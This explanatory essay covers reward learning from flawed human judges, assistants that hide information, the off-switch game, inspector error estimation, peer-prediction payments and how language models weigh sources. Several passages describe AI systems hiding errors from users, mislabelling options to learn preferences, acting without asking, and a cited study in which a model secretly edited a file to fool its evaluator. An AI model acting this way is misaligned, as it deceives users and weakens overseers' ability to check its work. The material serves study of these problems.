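The AI can solve this if she also rates a program whose flaw she notices. Suppose she gives 2 points to the valid program whose flaw she missed, and −8 to another valid program whose flaw she saw. If the AI knows what she noticed, it can infer that validity is worth 2 points to her and a flaw −10. It can then work out that the first program is also worth −8 to her, although she approved of it.

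Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of the features that the judge believed she saw in the examples. She can misjudge some examples, provided that she recognised enough different features across them and the AI can identify her mistakes. The second condition is demanding because, to identify the flaws she missed, the AI must be able to find them itself.

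The AI would also need a list of the reviewer's concepts, which nobody has. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of goal and feedback that the exact model allows, and if the feedback determines the goal within the broader model. They propose building such a model from the internal features of a large language model. Research on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, suggests that many human concepts correspond to combinations of such features. Lang and Forré call their proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical.

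### When a helpful assistant hides information

In the examples so far, the AI interfered with what the judge sees because it was pursuing the wrong goal. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an assistant with exactly the user's goal would ever do the same. In their model, the assistant and the user both want the best outcome for her, but only she knows her preferences, and each may see things the other can't. The assistant interferes if its action gives her a less informative observation, in Blackwell's sense, than another action with the same effect on the world would have.

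If the assistant knows nothing that the user doesn't, it never needs to interfere with what she sees. Suppose it has a 50% chance of successfully installing CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off. The user can run an experiment that gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she should skip the experiment and score 0. With a log, she can run it only when the installation succeeded, for an average of 0.5 points. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its errors, whereas standard preference training could teach it to hide them.

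An assistant with private knowledge may have a reason to interfere with what the user sees. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which ones work with her other software but can't tell her; it can only remove versions from the list. It should remove the incompatible ones so that whatever she picks will work.

Whether this counts as hiding information depends on whether she knows the assistant's rule. If she does, she can infer from the short list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't do from the full list. Otherwise, she may wrongly conclude that the missing versions don't exist. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's strategy as a whole doesn't interfere in this sense, even if some of its individual actions do.

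If the assistant could tell her which versions are incompatible, it could leave the list alone. Emmons and colleagues prove that with an unlimited channel from the assistant to the user, there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant takes no interfering actions. The proof assumes that messages take no time or effort and that she understands them. Real messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so the assistant may still have some reason to interfere.

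An assistant might also interfere to learn what the user wants. Suppose it will later have to choose a computer for her and needs to know whether she prefers one built for graphics chips or one built for ordinary processors. Only two computers are available today, both of the ordinary kind, so her choice between them wouldn't reveal this preference. If the assistant mislabels one as a graphics machine, her choice does reveal it. The assistant is lying to her for her benefit. In the model, two-way communication also removes this incentive, because she can just state her preference.

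Human error provides another reason. Suppose a user must choose between two settings, one of which is worth nothing and the other either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A long manual tells her which setting is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she expects a difference of 4 points. If she follows the same choice rule as Lang and colleagues' judge, with β = 1, the results are:

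| | Wrong choices | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, difference of 1 | 27% | 0.73 |
| Manual, difference of 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, overall | 13% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The summary is better, but by less than 2%, because most of the extra mistakes with the manual happen when little is at stake. The assistant has no private knowledge to communicate here, and the theorems about communication don't apply because they assume the user always makes the best choice.

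Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a user picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes. The user sees the first attribute of every product, while the assistant sees the second attribute of some of them and can hide products from her. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant saw no second attributes, every additional hidden product lowered the average result. The more attributes it saw, the more products it was worth hiding, until this wasted too much of what the user knew. If the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by effectively choosing for her, hiding four of the five products.

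### Why a better-informed human may get fewer questions

Limited views also affect when an AI should wait for permission. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI can act at once, shut itself down, or wait and let a human decide. If the human is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI never does worse by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases where each side sees something the other doesn't.

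In one example, an AI has a program that deletes files for a user. The AI knows whether the program is type A or type B, and the user knows which of three operating system versions she has. All six combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

| System version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user knows only the first digit of her version, the AI should always ask. She will approve the program on version 2 and refuse it on version 1, which gives an average of 1 point. If the AI ran type A without asking, the average would be 0.83.

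Now suppose she knows the full version number. If the AI always asks, she will approve the program on versions 1.1 and 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average of 1.17 points. The AI can raise the average to 1.33 by running type A without asking and asking only about type B, so the better-informed user gets fewer questions.

This happens because she can't see the program's type. On version 1.0 she would like to approve type A and refuse type B, but she has to treat them alike, so she refuses both. By running type A itself, the AI gains the point that her refusal would have lost. It loses nothing on version 1.1, where she would have approved type A anyway. When she knew only the first digit, she refused everything on version 1, so running type A would also have lost 2 points on version 1.1.

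If the AI could tell the human the type, she would approve exactly the four combinations with a positive value. The AI could then ask her every time, for an average of 1.67 points. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can communicate everything it sees loses nothing by always deferring to the human. The effect is less predictable when the AI can communicate only part of what it sees. In some games they construct, allowing the AI one more message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

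Asking fewer questions does no harm in this example, since the user is better off on average. The danger, which the model leaves out, is that the points may not capture everything she cares about. Asking her gives her a chance to object, which she loses if the AI runs type A by itself. Garber and colleagues give this as a reason to care about deference even when it lowers the score.

They also consider a user who infers nothing from the fact that the AI is asking. Giving her more information can lower the score she and the AI achieve together. When it does, the AI would have a reason to keep her less informed, as it did with the manual and the summary.

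### What the models leave out, and how they compare with experiments

All of this theory assumes a single human and an AI that finds its best strategy. Finding the best joint strategy is intractable in general, so real systems may behave differently. The off-switch results also assume that the game lasts one round, that asking the human has no downside and that the human is rational. Lang and colleagues' judge has fixed preferences and considers everything on the screen, whereas Xing's inattentive judges could miss an error even in a complete log.

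Lang and colleagues' model also omits any direct effect of the AI's actions on what the judge sees, which depends instead on the state of the world. This omission may matter more, because real AI systems write many of the reports that people use to judge them. The automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident flagged far fewer actions when it could also read the model's reasoning. Showing a judge more can therefore make the judgement worse if the AI wrote the extra material.

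Experiments with language models support the prediction that training can reward the appearance of good work. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which a model secretly edited a file so that its simulated evaluator would believe the model had completed a checklist. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which people with limited time or expertise overrated a model's answers and programs. Neither study measured the judges' beliefs, so neither tests the precise thresholds or the ambiguity theorem.

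The closest test of the remedy is a 2026 experiment by Harris and colleagues. Describing the evaluator's weakness to a model during training made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers later, at least in most training runs. The theory predicts this, since a learner that knows about the weakness doesn't have to treat every reward as a sign of good work. But the researchers invented the evaluator, so they knew its weakness exactly. In a real factory, someone would have to find out what the manager believes when she sees a smooth housing, for example by asking her before a mechanic opens the machine.

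## Estimating and correcting the distortion

A factory rarely knows its inspectors' error rates, and it usually has no record of the machines' true states to check the inspectors' reports against. Statisticians can still estimate these rates by comparing the reports with one another, if they make assumptions about how mistakes arise.

### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose two inspectors check the same 1,000 machines in poor light. Each is right with probability r, whether a machine is faulty or sound, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

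agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

If the two inspectors agree on 680 machines, r is either 80% or 20%. Reversing every report would leave the agreement unchanged, so the AI can't tell from agreement alone whether the inspectors are usually right or usually wrong. It has to assume that they do better than chance.

Independence is a riskier assumption. If the second inspector copies the first one's entry half of the time and checks the machine herself otherwise, agreement rises to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 68% = 84%. The formula now gives an accuracy of 91%, although each inspector is still right only 80% of the time. If 10% of the machines are faulty and both inspectors mark one as faulty, an AI that relies on the formula will estimate a 92% chance that it is faulty, but the correct figure is 40%.

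Even if the AI knew the inspectors' true accuracy, it would also need evidence about whether one copied the other, such as the times at which they filed their entries. If both inspectors are 80% accurate, two independent marks mean a 64% chance of a fault, while a mark and its copy mean a 31% chance. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule that uses only the reports and their accuracy can be right in both cases.

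### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Real inspectors differ in skill, and two of them provide only one rate of agreement from which to work out two accuracies. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for larger groups, which also allows each person to have different rates of misses and false alarms. It works like this:

1. Guess the state of every machine, for example by majority vote.
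2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the share of faulty machines and each inspector's error rates.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate each machine's chance of being faulty.
4. Return to step 2 with these chances in place of the guesses, so that a machine with a 53% chance counts as 0.53 of a faulty machine. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Carla, Dan and Eve each check all 1,000 machines, 100 of which are faulty, and their reports come out in exactly the average proportions. The first round gives these estimates:

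| | Carla | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, true rate | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Faults caught, first estimate | 81% | 84% | 72% |
| Sound machines marked, true rate | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Sound machines marked, first estimate | 4% | 8% | 18% |

The majority vote makes Dan look better than Carla at catching faults. Further rounds correct this, and the estimates settle at the true rates. Verdicts on individual machines change too. If Dan and Eve mark a machine as faulty and Carla passes it, the majority verdict is faulty. The machine's estimated chance of being faulty is 53% after one round, 43% after two and 22% in the end, so the algorithm's final verdict matches Carla's.

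The algorithm assumes that once a machine's state is fixed, one inspector's mistake gives no information about another's. Marks from only three inspectors aren't enough to test this assumption, because their eight possible combinations give seven independent frequencies and the model has seven unknowns. With four inspectors, there would be 15 frequencies and nine unknowns, so some kinds of dependence would show up as a poor fit. But the algorithm will count machines with cracks behind the guard plates as sound no matter how many inspectors there are.

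*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) illustrates why independence matters. When language models held separate readings that were independent given a machine's state, combining the models' probabilities gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. In another task, where the answer depended on whether different models' specifications were compatible, combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that read all the specifications was right in all 60.

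Developers also use agreement to decide which AI-written labels to trust. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to grade single steps of biological reasoning, for which expert labels are too expensive. Several automatic labellers judged each step, and the training considered whether they agreed on that step and on similar ones. The paper's proof assumes that a reliability score based on this agreement equals the label's chance of being right. That seems optimistic, since three of the labellers are the same kind of AI judge with different background material in the prompt.

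### Paying for reports that nobody can check

These methods estimate errors after people have reported. Economists have also looked for payments that make people report honestly, even if nobody will ever check the reports against the truth.

The simplest idea is to pay an inspector when her report matches a colleague's, but this can reward lying. In poor light, an inspector who sees a crack should think the machine is 31% likely to be faulty. She should therefore expect her colleague to mark it faulty only 38% of the time, so she would earn more on average by writing "OK".

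Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, solves this by paying for the prediction that her report implies. If she writes "faulty", the factory calculates a 38% chance that her colleague will mark the machine too. If she writes "OK", it calculates 22%. It then pays her $100 minus $100 times the squared error of that prediction:

| Her report | Colleague writes "faulty" | Colleague writes "OK" |
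|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | $62 | $85 |
| "OK" | $39 | $95 |

If an inspector saw a crack and her colleague is honest, she earns $76.33 on average by reporting it and $73.50 by hiding it. If she saw none, she also earns $2.84 more on average by telling the truth than by lying. The factory can increase the difference by scaling up the payments, but it needs to know the fault rate and the inspectors' error rates to calculate the payments.

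The inspectors can defeat the scheme by colluding. If both always write "OK", each earns $95 per machine without inspecting any, compared with an average of $81 for honest work. They don't have to discuss it, because an inspector who expects her colleague to always write "OK" does best by doing the same.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh suggested rewarding inspectors for how often their reports agree on the same machine, minus how often their reports agree on different machines. Two inspectors who always write "OK" then earn nothing, since they agree 100% of the time on both shared and unrelated machines. Honest inspectors agree on 68% of shared machines and 61.5% of unrelated ones, so they earn a little. But two inspectors who conspire to flag only machines with odd serial numbers will agree on 100% of shared machines and 50% of unrelated ones, and earn far more than the honest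 pair.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the factory to know any error rates. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Part of the payment is for accurate predictions, and the rest depends on how much more common a person's answer is than the group predicted:

score = log₂(actual share / typical predicted share)

If 30% of a large group write "faulty" and the typical prediction was 20%, "faulty" scores +0.58 and "OK" scores −0.19. People can expect to score higher by answering honestly because those who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so each person expects the group to underestimate how common their own true answer is.

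The same comparison can sometimes expose a shared mistake. Suppose the 30% know that this model cracks behind its guard plate and expect most colleagues to overlook it, while the other 70% have never considered it. "Faulty" is then more popular than predicted, which is a reason to believe it even though most people disagree. The comparison can't expose a mistake that everybody makes.

A group can exploit this payment too. If 20 people out of 100 agree to write "faulty" whatever they think, the share of "faulty" answers rises from 30% to 44%. If the typical prediction stays the same, the score for "faulty" nearly doubles to 1.14.

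### How language models weigh conflicting sources

A language model that reads a hundred web pages also has to weigh their sources, generally without data on how often each source is wrong. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products, with each claim attributed to an invented source. The models usually preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

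Repetition reversed this order. When a social media user's claim appeared twice under the same username, every model preferred it to a government's claim that appeared once. The repetition shifted the models' preferences by 30 percentage points on average. Two tables from different users shifted them by 34 points, but a single table attributed to both users shifted them by only 6. The models therefore responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many people made the claim.

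Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but often not enough to restore the original order. Training one small model further and giving it an instruction about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%. Schuster and colleagues tested models with at most 72 billion parameters and did not let them reason before answering, so newer systems may do better.

They also presented every claim in the same plain table, which ruled out any effect of style. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein had studied style in 2024 and found that models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored scientific references and neutral tone.

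Some recent models handle repeated evidence very well when the prompt states exactly how it arose. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested four models on problems with two sources and three reports from each. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompts stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. Three matching reports from one source should raise a 50% probability to 86% if their errors are independent, to 74% and 69% at two intermediate levels of dependence, and to 65% if the reports are copies.

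Developers often tell models to count each source only once, which is correct when reports are copies but wastes evidence otherwise. On 744 problems with independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction perfectly, and their answers got worse, typically missing by about 21 percentage points. The rule alone would produce that much error, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exactly right. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction on only 165 of the 744 problems, yet its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies.

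Telling models how reliable a source is has a less regular effect. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave models a rate from a source described as reliable or unreliable, then showed them evidence against that rate. A good reasoner would discount the unreliable source from the start and abandon its rate sooner. Qwen3-32B did both, Gemma-3-12B only discounted the source, Qwen3-8B only abandoned the rate sooner, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither.

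In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models received hints on four-option questions, along with the accuracy of each hint's source. A source that is right 25% of the time gives no information about such a question, and one that is right 90% of the time should strongly influence the answer, but the models' responses didn't match the stated accuracy. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed the most recent evidence more consistently than the evidence labelled as reliable. Shao and colleagues report in *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) that models can identify cues about where evidence came from and still not use them.

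A developer who wants a model to weigh reporters correctly should test it on cases with known answers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the right weight also depends on the model's own errors, since a source that is right 80% of the time deserves more weight from a model that is usually wrong about the subject than from one that is rarely wrong.

### When both wants and errors are unknown

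All of this concerns facts, which someone could in principle check. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is worse for what people want.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R contains everything she wants, and the planner p turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. An AI that has watched her for long enough may know her behaviour, p(R), perfectly, and it must then work out p and R separately. Suppose a manager keeps some cracked machines running. At least four explanations fit everything she does:

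| Her planner | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Sensible, but she overlooks some cracks | Safe machines |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what she does in every situation |
| Fixed habits that ignore her wants | Nothing |
| Picks what she thinks is the worst option, and overlooks some cracks | Dangerous machines |

All four predict the same action in every possible situation, so further observation can't separate them. In the ambiguity theorem of Lang and colleagues, the learner at least had a correct account of what the judge believed. Here it has none, and any reward function will fit if the planner is strange enough. Whatever the AI then does, its choice will be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits.

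When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program for the second or third row needs only the manager's behaviour and a few extra instructions. The program for the fourth row is about as short as the one for the first, because "find the lowest score" takes no more code than "find the highest", and reversing the sign of every want adds almost no code.

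They also argue that the first explanation is probably longer than the second and third, because it has to specify what counts as a mistake. People will pay more for an item after seeing an irrelevant large number, and also for better chocolate. We call only the effect of the number an error, and we can't get that judgement from the behaviour alone.

Critics call this part of the argument weak because, if a person's behaviour comes from wants and imperfect planning, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain both, however complicated they are. They add that the argument would also stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann present the disputed step as a conjecture. But the critics' reply doesn't rule out the reversed explanation in the fourth row, and an AI that acted on it would do the opposite of what the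 manager wants.

An AI that only partly knows how a person makes decisions also can't fully recover her preferences. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), if the AI assumes only that she gradually learns to choose well, it can infer her favourite action in each situation from her behaviour, but not how she ranks the others. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even an AI that knows exactly how she makes decisions can't rule out rewards that she gains in one state and gives back in the next.

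*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unknowns in a common economic model of behaviour. With ten states and two actions, the model has 211 unknowns, but perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour supplies only 10 numbers. The paper also cites work showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every explanation that fits the person's behaviour. An AI can rely on those predictions without knowing which explanation is true.

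### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that an AI can learn what people want. People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that an AI could also use.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such assumptions. They simulated people who moved around small grids to collect rewards and who were short-sighted, overconfident, easily tempted or otherwise biased. The learner assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. It also assumed either that the person is close to rational, or that it already knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It then inferred the rewards, and the researchers measured how well an ideal planner would do by pursuing them:

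| What the learner assumed about people | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| They plan the same way in similar tasks | 3% |
| They always choose the best action | 67% |
| They are rational apart from random slips | 80% |
| They plan the same way and are close to rational | 86% |
| They plan the same way, and their wants are known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |

The first row is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann would predict, and one modest addition changes the result greatly. But the simulated people planned the same way in every task, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption about real people. It is also unrealistic to expect to know what someone wants in seven-eighths of all tasks. With a perfectly rational person, the neural network that learned the planning reached only about 87% of the maximum, compared with 98% for an exact calculation.

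Intervening can replace some of these assumptions. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses between tools and an AI that sees her choices but not the results. Suppose she mistakes half of all failures for successes. A tool that works 60% of the time then seems to her to work 80% of the time. She behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose tool does work 80% of the time, so the AI can only guess which user it is watching.

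A user with confirmation bias ignores more failures the more she trusts a tool. The AI can detect this by making the tool fail many times in a row, because an unbiased user will stop using it while a strongly biased one will continue. But the test can't identify a user who notices every failure and overlooks some successes, because she sees a run of failures just as an unbiased user does. Measuring how often the tool actually works would help more in that case, but the AI in the model can't do this.

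The factory can use the same approach when the inspector ticks "keep running" on a cracked machine. It could pay her $50 for every crack she finds on 20 machines where a mechanic has already located the cracks, so that it knows roughly what she wants during this task. If she still misses the cracks, she probably ticked "keep running" because of poor eyesight or a blocked view. If she finds them all, she may have been willing to run cracked machines, or she may look harder when paid.

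### From a diagram to an audit

An analyst can combine these methods to examine a real system, first drawing the path from the state of the world to the data and marking every point where the information could change. For the inspector who works in good light, the path starts with a crack that may or may not be behind a guard plate. It continues through what she has time to see, what she concludes and what she is willing to report, then through the form and the clerk's typing to the database.

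Next, the analyst lists the situations that lead to the same entry. "OK" could mean a machine in good condition, a crack the inspector overlooked, a crack nobody could see from outside, a row she skipped, a fault she kept quiet about or a typing error. Each calls for a different remedy.

The third step is to work out what the data can establish. Without any assumptions about errors, her 125 marks are compatible with any number of faulty machines from 0 to 1,000, just as in the worst-case bounds for missing reports. The analyst therefore has to assume something, and should vary whatever is in doubt. This is called sensitivity analysis. With the correction formula for misses and false alarms, the estimated number of faulty machines is:

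| Share of faults she catches | No false alarms | 5% of sound machines marked | 10% of sound machines marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 208 | 136 | 50 |
| 80% | 156 | 100 | 36 |
| 95% | 132 | 83 | 29 |

The total depends more on the false-alarm rate than on how many faults she catches. The number of faults she misses, which matters more for safety, ranges from 1 to 83 across the same nine cases.

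The last step is to choose the measurement that best separates the remaining possibilities. A second inspector would be cheap, but she couldn't see behind the guard plates either, whereas a mechanic who strips the machine can. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recommend asking the question expected to yield the most information per unit of cost. In their word-sorting task, this cut the learning time by more than 57% compared with asking for single labels.

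However, the information has to be about the question the factory wants to answer. Stripping a marked machine resolves 0.94 bits of uncertainty about that machine, compared with only 0.16 bits for an unmarked one. But if the factory wants to know whether 2.3% or 10% of the unmarked machines are faulty, and considers both equally likely, stripping one unmarked machine provides about 0.02 bits of information about that rate, while stripping a marked one provides none.

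Because both of the inspector's error rates are in doubt, the factory has a mechanic take apart 50 machines chosen at random from all 1,000. Suppose six of the 50 are marked, and four of those six are faulty. Of the 44 unmarked machines, one is faulty.

On its own, the audit gives a fault rate of 5 in 50, or 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. That is 33 to 218 machines, a slightly wider range than the one in the table. It is more useful in combination with the reports:

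125 × 4/6 + 875 × 1/44 = 83 + 20 = 103 faulty machines

The standard error, a measure of the estimate's typical error, falls from about 42 machines to 31, because the reports already divide the machines into a group with many faults and a group with few. However, one fault among 44 unmarked machines is compatible with anything from 1 to 105 faults among all 875. Finding no faults wouldn't have been very reassuring either, since the mechanic would find none 36% of the time even if the inspector had missed 20.

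If the factory mainly wants to know how many faults she missed, the next 50 machines should all be unmarked. If the crack she missed was behind a guard plate, the mechanic could start by removing the plates from a random sample of unmarked machines, which takes less time than stripping the machines.

An audit shows that a fault is missing from the records, but not why. To find out, the factory could choose half the machines at random and tell the inspector in advance that the mechanic will check those. If she reports clearly more faults in that half, she had been withholding some or not looking carefully, and regular audits should help. If she reports the same number in both halves and the mechanic keeps finding cracks behind the plates, the factory needs a sensor there or a new inspection routine.
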